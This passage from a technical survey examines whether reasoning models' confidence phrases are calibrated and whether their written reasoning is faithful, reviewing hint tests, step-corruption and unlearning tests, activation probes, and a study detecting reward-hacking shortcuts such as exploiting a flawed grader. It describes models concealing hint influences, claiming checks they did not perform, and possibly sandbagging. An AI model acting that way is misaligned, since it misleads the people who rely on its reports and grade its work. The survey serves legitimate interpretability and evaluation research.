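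| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 71.3% | 56.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | 67.9% | 55.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after | 69.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |

The checking may have improved the answers, but the experiment doesn't establish this. When Jang and colleagues trained Llama on random confidence labels instead of the real ones, its GSM8K accuracy was 2.1 points lower, which removes most of the gain, and its responses were 49 tokens shorter on average. The real labels therefore mattered, but they changed checking, length and possibly other features of the reasoning at once. A direct test would be to stop the trained model from checking and measure whether its accuracy falls.

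Jang and colleagues also tried prompting the trained model to take a different approach whenever it stated low confidence in advance. On the 143 questions where it stated 10% confidence, accuracy rose by 55 points. Another try was therefore worthwhile on questions where the model had low confidence. But the researchers had asked for this second attempt and didn't compare it with running the model again, so the result is only weak evidence about the checks the model had started making unprompted.

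## Testing whether confident and doubtful phrases are calibrated

A developer can test the calibration of free phrases such as "definitely" and "maybe" in five stages:

1. Split the reasoning text into steps.
2. Score how certain each step sounds.
3. Measure how good each step is, without regard to its tone.
4. Compare the two.
5. Repeat the comparison on tasks that the model did not train on.

### Splitting the text and scoring its tone

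Gani and colleagues split reasoning text wherever the model left a blank line. This takes little effort, but one paragraph can contain both "this is definitely the only root" and "no, I missed one", and a single score would describe neither. Splitting by sentence avoids most of this problem. Solutions also differ greatly in length, and pooling the steps of all solutions lets the longest ones dominate the average, so Gani and colleagues averaged within each solution first.

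Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, rated the decisiveness of each step from 0 to 1 after reading some example ratings. In those examples, a sentence saying that someone was "probably" born in a certain town gets 0.689, and "The answer is 100" gets 1.

On 300 short factual answers containing phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain", Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with survey data on how people understand such phrases. On 759 longer passages, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.63. Neither set was reasoning text, but the longer passages are probably closer to it. The choice of judge also matters. A smaller version of Gemini had a correlation of 0.83 on the short answers when it rated 20 at a time, but only 0.44 when it rated them one by one.

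A judge's ratings of tone can match people's and still be misleading, because tone alone doesn't show what a phrase is about. "That's wrong, I dropped a minus sign" sounds decisive, but it expresses doubt about an earlier step. A plain "x = 4" also sounds decisive, although it contains no self-assessment, so a model that stops commenting on its work will seem more certain. Gemini's instructions also give the highest score to any answer that avoids the question, and one example rates "not enough information" at 1. A step in which the model writes that it can't decide may therefore count as fully confident. A safer method would first mark the sentences that contain evaluative language, then record which step each one refers to, and then score the certainty.

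### Measuring the steps and making the comparison

The best way to test the phrase "this step is right" is to have a program or a careful human reader check the step. The share of continuations that succeed is only a rough substitute. Other kinds of phrase need their own standards. For example, "I checked this" is accurate only if the check took place.

Confident wording can bias whoever labels the steps, as it biased the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested. The labeller should therefore see the steps without the evaluative phrases.

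A simple table can show how often the steps beside each phrase were right. Converting the phrases to probabilities also makes it possible to compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. The main confounder is question difficulty. Harder questions can produce both more "maybe" and more errors, so the word can predict errors even if it doesn't distinguish weak steps from sound ones within a solution. Comparing several attempts at the same question, as Nyandwi and colleagues did, removes this effect. Steps from one solution also tend to go wrong together, so a thousand steps from 20 solutions are much weaker evidence than a thousand steps from 500.

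The test must include new tasks because calibration often transfers poorly to them, as it did for RLCR's stated confidence. There is no reason to expect the calibration of phrases to transfer better.

### Comparing tone with internal confidence

Labels for individual steps are expensive, so Gani and colleagues instead compared how decisive a step sounds (D) with the model's internal confidence (C). Their formula, 1 − |D − C|, gives a score of 0.79 to a step with a decisiveness of 0.69 and an internal confidence of 0.90.

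To score a whole dataset, the method averages the values for the steps within each solution, sorts the solutions by internal confidence and divides them into equal-sized groups. The final score is an average over the groups, with more weight on groups that cover a wider range of confidence. The weighting stops a model that is nearly always confident from getting a high score just by always sounding confident.

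They estimated internal confidence in three ways:

| Estimate | How it works | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Averages the probabilities of the step's tokens, using activations to select those most related to the previous step, then blends the result with earlier steps | A sudden loss of confidence shows up only in part |
| Token probabilities | Measures how strongly the model favours one next token over the alternatives | The wording affects it directly, and its scale is arbitrary |
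| Repeated sampling | Restarts the model ten times from just before the step and counts how many continuations agree with it | A mistake that the model makes every time gets full confidence |

The activation estimate gives 40% of the weight to the current step and 60% to the running total. If the running total is 0.90 and the current step is 0.50, the estimate falls only to 0.74. The token estimate averages the negative log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. A value of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean a 75% chance of anything, and a different divisor would have produced different gaps between tone and confidence.

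Gani and colleagues give an example in which sampling confidence was higher for a model that answered wrongly than for one that answered correctly. In a story puzzle, someone moves a logbook, and the question is where another character would look for it. QwQ-32B wrongly gave the logbook's latest location, in three short steps with a sampling confidence of 1.000. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model found the right answer in 147 steps, with a sampling confidence of 0.535.

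### How well tone matched internal confidence

The study tested seven models: DeepSeek-R1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, QwQ-32B, and ordinary and reasoning-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It used five datasets: AIME (competition mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), LegalBench (legal tasks) and MuSR (story puzzles). It used 1,000 questions from each dataset, except for AIME (933) and MuSR (756). The main comparison across all five datasets included only the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and QwQ-32B.

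Those two models scored between 0.65 and 0.79 without special prompting, but these scores are hard to interpret on their own. Two unrelated numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, which would give a score of 0.67. A model that always sounded 0.75 certain, while its internal confidence varied evenly between 0.65 and 0.85, would score 0.95 even though its wording never changed with its confidence.

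Rank correlations are more informative because they show whether steps that sound surer also tend to have higher internal confidence. A value of 1 would mean that both measures rank the steps in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. Across individual steps, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.45 with the token estimate, 0.21 with the activation estimate and 0.16 with the sampling estimate. Even the 0.45 may be inflated, because many different words can follow "maybe", so hesitant wording may itself lower the token estimate.

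The models' tone also changed too little with difficulty. The DeepSeek model's accuracy was 62.8% on AIME and 6.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, but its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. Some of its steps on the harder questions were no doubt correct, but probably too few to justify that tone. Text that sounds too sure for a model's accuracy can still understate its internal confidence, and across the study, understating internal confidence was more common than overstating it. By the activation estimate, internal confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% of examples and fell short of it in 27%.

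Prompts telling the models to express their confidence accurately left the faithfulness scores almost unchanged on average, though they often improved the answers. One such prompt raised the DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy from 62.8% to 77.2%, while its faithfulness score, measured by the token estimate, rose only from 0.788 to 0.797.

Internal confidence helps predict whether a solution is correct. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions were right, using only the sequence of token confidences in each solution. On new questions, the network distinguished right solutions from wrong ones better than a simple average of the final token confidences did, and the signal was generally strongest near the end. Averaging confidence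 over a step discards some of this information, and low confidence early in a solution is weaker evidence of an error than low confidence near the end.

### A model that sounds more doubtful but isn't

The Llama comparison mentioned earlier is the study's clearest case of restyling. The reasoning-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B learned from SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics and science problems. The table compares the two versions on SuperGPQA.

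| | Ordinary Llama | Reasoning-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 0.804 | 0.463 |
| Internal confidence, from activations | 0.841 | 0.888 |
| Internal confidence, from token probabilities | 0.739 | 0.787 |
| Faithful calibration, using activations | 0.821 | 0.529 |
| Faithful calibration, using token probabilities | 0.797 | 0.602 |
| Median length in tokens | 800 | 7,300 |

Average decisiveness was 0.037 below the activation estimate of average internal confidence before the training and 0.425 below it afterwards. A gap of 0.425 in every solution would by itself give a score of 0.575, so most of the mismatch behind the final score of 0.529 is a general understatement of confidence. The model had learned to write hesitantly even though both estimates of its internal confidence had gone up.

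The same training had a less clear effect on Qwen2.5 7B. Its decisiveness on SuperGPQA fell from 0.959 to 0.584. Its internal confidence fell from 0.909 to 0.822 by the token estimate but rose slightly by the activation estimate. A small part of the added doubt in its wording may therefore reflect a real drop in internal confidence.

Both models learned by supervised training on a stronger model's output, with no reward, and the stronger model's doubts may not match the places where the two models tend to fail. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it could in principle make doubt more common where that model tends to fail. The Llama result shows that a model's tone can change a lot without a matching change in its confidence, but it can't show that a reward would have the same effect.

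Faithful calibration can also fall without the text becoming less truthful. Gani and colleagues reported no accuracy figures for this pair of models, but suppose the reasoning-trained Llama was right 45% of the time. This is plausible, since the DeepSeek model and QwQ-32B got 40% and 47% on the same dataset. Wording that sounds 0.46 certain would then be closer to the model's actual accuracy, on average, than wording that sounds 0.80 certain. The model would mislead its readers less even though it expressed its internal confidence less faithfully. Determining whether the added doubt was useful would require checking it against which steps were correct.

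### Changing the phrases

Phrases and confidence can be correlated without either affecting the other. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, therefore tried to change the phrases. They collected reasoning from seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added the words "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability of the chosen option. This probability is an internal measure, not the model's stated confidence.

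They then used a regression to find the phrases of one to five words that best predicted this probability. The predictions often didn't match the words' ordinary meaning. In a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen, "perhaps" predicted lower confidence, but "option perhaps answer" predicted higher confidence. Other phrases, such as "km upstream", which predicted low confidence, probably just identified the type of problem.

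Next, they told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases affect confidence, but their other results make this doubtful:

- Telling the models to use the same phrases more often also lowered ECE, in five of the seven.
- Accuracy changed along with the wording. In a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3, ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.166 while accuracy rose from 75.9% to 82.6%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence must have risen, from about 96% to 99%.
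- At a given length of reasoning, average confidence was nearly the same whether the models avoided the phrases, used more of them or got no instruction.

As a control, the models were also told to avoid randomly chosen phrases, which made their expected calibration error (ECE) worse. But this cut accuracy by 2 to 47 percentage points, so it disrupted the reasoning too much to be a fair control. The experiment shows that instructions about wording can change both answers and calibration. To isolate a phrase's effect, a researcher would have to edit only that phrase in a finished solution and then ask for the model's confidence.

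### Cutting the reasoning at "wait"

A test by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, comes closer to this. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and looked for expressions such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". For each one, they did the following:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the expression.
2. Add the model's original final answer and read its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, from the probabilities of the possible ratings.
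3. Do the same with the reasoning cut at the end of the sentence that contains the expression.
4. Compare the two confidences.

If the model's doubt affected its stated confidence, the second value in each pair should usually be lower. In Qwen3-VL-4B, 78.5% of the pairs differed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version trained by reinforcement learning to give calibrated confidence expressed doubt in 57.2% of its solutions, compared with 22.5% for the original. Its confidence changed more often, with 49.0% of pairs differing by no more than 0.02, but neither model's confidence fell systematically.

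The absence of a fall in confidence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test always supplied the final answer. If "wait" leads the model to make a correction that carries into the final answer, confidence in that answer should rise. These rises could cancel out falls in other cases. The large share of pairs with almost no change is harder to explain this way, at least in the original model. A better test would separate expressions that precede a correction from those that cast doubt on the final answer.

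Yang and colleagues' other results also suggest that calibration training improved confidence scores without tying them more closely to the reasoning. Training reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 and raised its AUROC from 0.54 to 0.76. The researchers then compared the model's confidence in sound solutions with its confidence in copies that had one planted error in the image description, the reasoning or the answer. The average difference was only 0.059 before training and 0.053 after. Some errors may have been too subtle to notice, since another model identified the faulty copy in only about three quarters of pairs.

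Hiding the whole reasoning text lowered the original model's confidence by 0.043 on average but had no detectable effect on the trained model's confidence. A model can be well calibrated largely without using its reasoning text if it estimates how difficult the question is. These were small models answering questions about images, so larger text-only models may behave differently.

### Whether internal confidence affects behaviour

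Comparing phrases with internal confidence is more useful if that confidence affects what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using four-option factual questions that the models answered without written reasoning. They first recorded each model's confidence when it had to answer, then asked the same questions again with an option to decline. GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline when its earlier confidence was 0.1 higher.

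They then changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They computed the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the activations while the model answered new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. The model declined to answer 28.2% of questions when its activations were unchanged, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

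This intervention may have changed the model's tendency to decline as well as its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining, so the difference in activations may partly represent that tendency. The GPT-4o result doesn't have this weakness, because confidence was measured before the model could decline, but it is only a correlation. Together, the two results are reasonable evidence that internal confidence influences whether the model declines.

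In all four models tested, the models' verbal ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", also helped predict when they would decline to answer, even after accounting for confidence based on token probabilities. The ratings were worse at predicting whether answers were right, so a self-assessment can help predict a model's behaviour even when it is a poor predictor of correctness. It is unknown whether this extends to a "maybe" in the middle of a long solution.

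### An experiment that isolates the reward

A developer could test how a reward affects evaluative phrases by training four versions of the same starting model. All four use the ordinary outcome reward, and three add a score for the reasoning text.

| Version | Score for the text | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | None | How much ordinary reinforcement learning changes the phrases |
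| Text-only reward | A judge without the answer key rates whether the certainty and doubt seem justified | What the model learns from a judge who can't check the facts |
| Truth-checked reward | A program scores the phrases against whether each step was right | What the model learns when accurate phrases pay |
| Shuffled scores | The truth-checked scores, reassigned at random among attempts at the same question | What an extra score does when it carries no information |

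Shuffling the text scores within each question preserves their average and spread but breaks the link between each score and the text it was given for. If the truth-checked and shuffled versions change in the same way, the truth of the phrases didn't cause the change. The text-only scores should have a similar spread, so that an effect of the scores' strength isn't mistaken for an effect of the kind of score used.

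The truth-checked reward needs a probability for each phrase. One of Gani and colleagues' prompts has values that could be a starting point: 92% for "almost certain", 69% for "probably" and 51% for "about even". If a step has a 70% chance of being right, the expected Brier penalty is lowest for "probably", the most accurate of the three phrases, at 0.210. It is 0.246 for "about even" and 0.258 for "almost certain".

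Penalizing only the phrases would teach the model to stop using them, since a solution without any would avoid the penalty. The program should therefore score a fixed number of steps, chosen at random after the model has finished, and treat a plain statement as a confident one. The model could still gain by adding trivial steps that are certain to be right. Reporting the results separately for easy and hard steps would reveal this. Arithmetic and algebra are good training material because a program can check many of their steps.

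Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a single run can develop a habit by chance. Five runs of each version would make 20 in total. If the truth-checked and shuffled rewards had the same effect, the chance that all five truth-checked runs would beat all five shuffled ones would be 1 in 252. Thousands of steps from a single run can't replace the extra runs, because they would all reflect any habit that run developed by chance.

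The tests should use new mathematics problems and then subjects absent from training, such as physics and law. The judge that identifies confident and doubtful phrases in these tests should come from a different model family than the training judge. It should also identify phrases missing from the original list, in case the model has replaced "definitely" with one of them.

### Calibration, restyling and blanket hedging

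The numbers below are invented to show what the experiment might find. Each version of the model comments on 1,000 steps from new tasks, and 700 of those steps are right. "Definitely" stands for 95% confidence, "probably" for 70% and "not sure" for 25%.

| | Before training | Calibrated | Restyled | Blanket hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Definitely": steps | 600 | 400 | 400 | 50 |
| Share right | 72% | 94% | 71% | 72% |
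| "Probably": steps | 300 | 400 | 400 | 900 |
| Share right | 69% | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| "Not sure": steps | 100 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Share right | 61% | 24% | 68% | 68% |
| Average certainty of the wording | 81% | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| ECE | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

All three trained versions sound more careful than the original, by almost the same amount. The calibrated and restyled versions use each phrase equally often, so counting "definitely" or "not sure" can't distinguish them. But rechecking the 200 "not sure" steps finds 152 of the 300 errors in the calibrated version and only 64 in the restyled one, about as many as rechecking 200 random steps would find.

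Blanket hedging has nearly as good an ECE as the calibrated version, but its AUROC is at chance. Model B in the earlier ten-answer table has the same fault.

If the truth-checked runs look like the calibrated column while the shuffled runs stay close to the original, the reward has made the phrases more informative. If the text-only runs look like the restyled column, their judge has rewarded prose for sounding careful. The outcome-reward runs may also improve, as OLMo-3's use of "wait" did, so the truth-checked runs need to outperform that baseline.

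A result like the calibrated column would still need a comparison of steps within attempts at the same problem, because the model might write "definitely" throughout easy problems and "not sure" throughout hard ones. That would help a user decide which solutions to trust but not which steps to check. If "definitely" steps are still right more often than "not sure" steps in this comparison, the model has learned something about its own work and not only about the difficulty of the problem.

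## Testing whether the written reasoning is faithful

Suppose a model writes "I checked this and it holds" in 100 solutions, and 95 of the answers are right. The phrase is a well-calibrated sign of a right answer, but the model might not have checked any of the 100 solutions. It may have learned to write the phrase on problems it usually gets right. In that case, the phrase wouldn't protect a developer who relies on it from mistakes that a real check would catch.

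Researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful by changing the prompt, the reasoning or the model and checking whether the answer responds as the reasoning implies. They also use the model's internal state to estimate when it settled on its answer. Comparing phrases in the reasoning with results can't show whether the reasoning is faithful. The table lists the main tests.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure can mean besides unfaithfulness |
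|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | The text mentions this particular influence | The text is incomplete, or the judge missed the mention |
| Remove or corrupt the reasoning | The answer depends on the text | The model restored the missing content itself |
| Erase a step from the model's parameters | The answer relied on knowledge that the step states | The erasure failed, or the model had another route to the answer |
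| Predict answers to altered questions | The explanation names factors that affect the answer | The explanation is true but too vague to predict from |
| Read the internal state | The answer takes shape as the text develops | The question was easy |

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran it as follows:

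1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, for example with A.
2. The researchers add a hint that favours another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to C.
4. Another model judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the reasoning counts as unfaithful.

With three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers failed. Nearly all failed when the hint was something less conspicuous, such as a line of metadata or black squares beside an option.

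Results vary widely between studies. According to Šekrst's summary, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models disclosed a hint in well under 20% of cases, and that outcome rewards improved this only up to an early plateau. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In only 11.8% of them was the hint missing from both the reasoning text and the answer. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint in more than half of the cases. The studies used different models, hints and judges, so a developer should compare two versions of a model on the same fixed test rather than compare them with published rates.

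The judge's accuracy needs checking too. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but mentions were rare, so a judge could agree that often by nearly always answering "no mention". Only 36% of the mentions their judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated their later tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

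The main weakness of the test is that a model can leave something out without misreporting it. Zaman and Srivastava sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, this chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With the other hints, it barely rose with more attempts. They take the rise under the professor hint as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of attempts has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a user normally reads only one attempt.

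### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text. But a model can often work out the missing content or ignore an obvious mistake, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the original text.

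Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, apply this idea to single steps. They change the numbers in a step by small random amounts and measure how far this moves the probability of the model's final answer. They do so once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed as well:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

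Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is ½ × (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. The model hardly needed this step, but the step could lead it to the answer when the earlier steps were unreliable. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps left most of its accuracy intact, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

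Some of these low scores may only reflect easy problems. If a model would assign the right answer a probability near 1 without any reasoning, no step can raise that probability much. Changing the numbers in a step is also a poor test when the step is mostly words.

### Checks that change nothing

Zhao and colleagues also examined steps in which the model verifies its own work. They altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check after them. A model that used the check should have recovered the right answer, but in some cases the model followed the wrong numbers. The researchers then shifted the model's activations on the words of the check, in a direction that separates high-scoring steps from decorative ones. This recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of those cases, so the check contained information that the model could have used but had not.

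Reasoning models rarely change an answer when they reconsider it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer, using five mathematics datasets. More than 90% of the reconsiderations confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text written after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

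A real check of a right answer should confirm it, so a check that only confirms an answer may still be real. It is more worrying that the models reconsidered more often on easy problems than on hard ones, where a second look would be more useful.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary models on solutions that stopped at either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer. Models trained on the longer solutions were 4.05 points more accurate on average, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Training on text that looks like self-correction can therefore improve a model without teaching it to correct itself.

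Checks in the middle of a solution are more useful than checks of a finished answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that when models explicitly corrected an intermediate step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. It also found that 20% of the corrected steps contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ mostly repeated their earlier reasoning when they verified a finished answer. A developer should therefore count the two kinds of check separately.

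### What reward training did to image-quality reasoning

A reward can make the reasoning text more informative while the model comes to rely on it less. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The models wrote about an image's quality and then gave the image a score. The reward depended on how well the scores agreed with human ratings, and no grader assessed the content of the reasoning.

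The researchers replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning the same model had written about a different, randomly chosen image. In a separate test, they replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings on KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted images. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement on the order, and 0 means none. "Score reward" means the model was rewarded for scores close to the human rating, and "rank reward" means it was rewarded for putting pairs of images in the right order.

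| Model | Own reasoning | Swapped reasoning, against ratings of the image shown | Swapped reasoning, against ratings of the other image | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Score reward, 7B | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Rank reward, 7B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Base, 32B | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Score reward, 32B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

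When given reasoning about a different image, the base models scored the image described in the text instead of the actual image. But they did just as well with filler text as with their own reasoning, so they didn't need the reasoning even though it could override the image. After training, the 7-billion-parameter models' scores followed the image and were largely unaffected by the swapped text, while the larger model was in between.

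A model should disregard a description of the wrong image. But the trained 7B model's reasoning has little effect on the score it gives an image, so a reader can't learn much from that reasoning about why the image got its score.

Training had still improved the reasoning text. When the 7B base model scored images using the score-rewarded model's reasoning, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained model also reached 0.88 using the base model's reasoning, so training had improved its direct judgment of images too. At 32B the text mattered more. The trained model's correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.66 when it used the base model's reasoning, and the base model's rose to 0.79 when it used the trained model's.

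Li and colleagues also tested whether the reward could teach a shortcut. They added an unverified preliminary rating to the prompt, which correctly indicated high or low quality for about 90% of the training images. The trained model had a correlation of 0.88 when the test ratings matched quality in the same way, and −0.01 when the ratings were reversed. A control model, trained with the ratings shuffled among the images, had correlations of about 0.81 to 0.82 in both tests. Even an arbitrary label, A for good images and B for bad ones, had a small, similar effect.

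Judging an image may need less written reasoning than solving a mathematics problem, so the effects may differ in size between the two tasks. The tests also examine only how the model uses its text when it gives a score, and writing the text may still have helped the model learn during training.

### Erasing a step from the model

Deleting a fact from a model's reasoning text is a weak test of faithfulness if the model still knows the fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the fact from the model's parameters. For each sentence of the reasoning, they train a copy of the model to make that sentence less likely, changing only layers that are thought to store facts. The copy then answers the question without writing any reasoning. They count the whole reasoning as faithful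 if erasing at least one sentence changes the answer.

The researchers confirmed that the models became less likely to produce the erased sentences. On average, at least 94.8% of the answers to 20 other questions stayed the same, and accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed. Across four small models and four datasets, between 22% and 71% of the reasoning passed. In 12 of the 16 combinations, this share was higher than the share that passed a planted-mistake test.

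If erasing a reasoning sentence changes the model's answer, the reasoning passes the test, which is evidence of faithfulness as long as the erasure was precise. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the erasure may have been incomplete or the model may have known another way to reach the answer. Longer reasoning also has more chances to pass, since only one sentence has to change the answer when erased. A useful control is to erase an unrelated sentence and check that the answer to the same question stays the same.

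The method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. It therefore tests whether the text matches information stored in the model, not whether writing the text helped. It is also hard to apply to arithmetic, which is less like recalling a stored fact.

Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate how well individual reasoning steps supported the answer. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of erasing the step. A grader that rewards steps for looking important may therefore reward steps that have little effect on the answer.

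### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which the researcher changes the factors that the model described as decisive, then checks whether the new answer matches what the reasoning implies. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income was too low. If the researcher doubles the income and the model still rejects the application, the explanation fails the test. If changing only the applicant's name reverses the decision, the explanation omitted something that influenced the decision.

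Chen, Zhong and colleagues had developed a test of this kind by 2024. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the same year by Mayne and colleagues, which found that explanations do help predict behaviour. The test needs a comparison with predictions made without the explanation, because anyone could guess that a higher income helps. Even a good prediction shows only that the explanation describes the model's behaviour, not that the model went through the written steps.

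This kind of test suits a model's claims that it checked a step. "I checked this step" implies that the model would have noticed an error. A developer can plant an error in the step, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model still writes that the step is correct, the claim is unreliable. The developer should also have the model continue from correct steps, since a model that objects to every step would also object to the planted errors.

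### Reading when the model has settled on its answer

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of finding a model's answer partway through its reasoning. They trained a probe on the model's activations to predict the final answer, cut off the reasoning to make the model answer immediately, and had another language model read the text so far and report whether the first model had committed to an answer.

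The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, which consists mostly of questions about known facts, and on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict the answer well before it was evident from the text. They measured the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader became more accurate as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where the answer emerged in the activations and the text at similar rates. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

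A model is therefore more likely to use its written reasoning when the question is hard. If it can answer without reasoning, it can still write pages of apparent deliberation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work that also found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

Boppana and colleagues then looked at backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations, which include many remarks beginning with "wait". In their main comparison, such remarks made up 2.0% of steps in DeepSeek-R1 responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% of steps in the others. The researchers argue that the remarks reflect real uncertainty because they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in internal confidence, but these figures show a weaker pattern. They also found no consistent link in timing between a remark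 and a change in the probe's confidence, so "wait" is some evidence that the model is uncertain about the question, but not about the step next to it.

Even after a probe predicts a model's answer with high confidence, further reasoning can correct that answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was answering a question about Python, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that was right for Python 2. Once the reasoning took into account that the question specified Python 3, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the right answer.

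Changing a model's internal state gives stronger evidence than reading it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted from activations whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, which reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model's written reasoning often justified the new decision.

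### Premature commitment as a sign of a shortcut

If a model reaches a hard answer too early, it may not have worked it out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested this with three kinds of shortcut in mathematics and code. The mathematics versions were:

- The prompt contained a professor's opinion that gave away the right answer.
- The right answer appeared as the question's index number, and reinforcement learning taught the model to use it.
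- The grader accepted any answer divisible by 5 as well as the right one, and reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit this.

A response counted as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or flawed grader in place and failed without it. After each reasoning step, the researchers made the model begin its answer and measured how concentrated its probabilities were on a few possible next tokens. When this concentration is plotted against the reasoning steps, the area under the curve is large if the model commits to an answer early and keeps it.

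Across three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, this measure of commitment separated shortcuts from ordinary reasoning with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95 in mathematics and 0.64 to 0.77 in code. GPT-4o did worse when it had only the text. In mathematics, its F1 was 0.59 to 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the measure of commitment. In code, its F1 was 0.22 to 0.63, compared with 0.63 to 0.80.

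Zhang and colleagues also had a model rate the chance that its answer would pass. In most settings, it gave lower ratings to answers reached by shortcuts than to those reached by ordinary reasoning. The researchers liken this to sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A more charitable reading is that the model was less sure of answers it couldn't derive. Either way, its stated confidence didn't match its early commitment.

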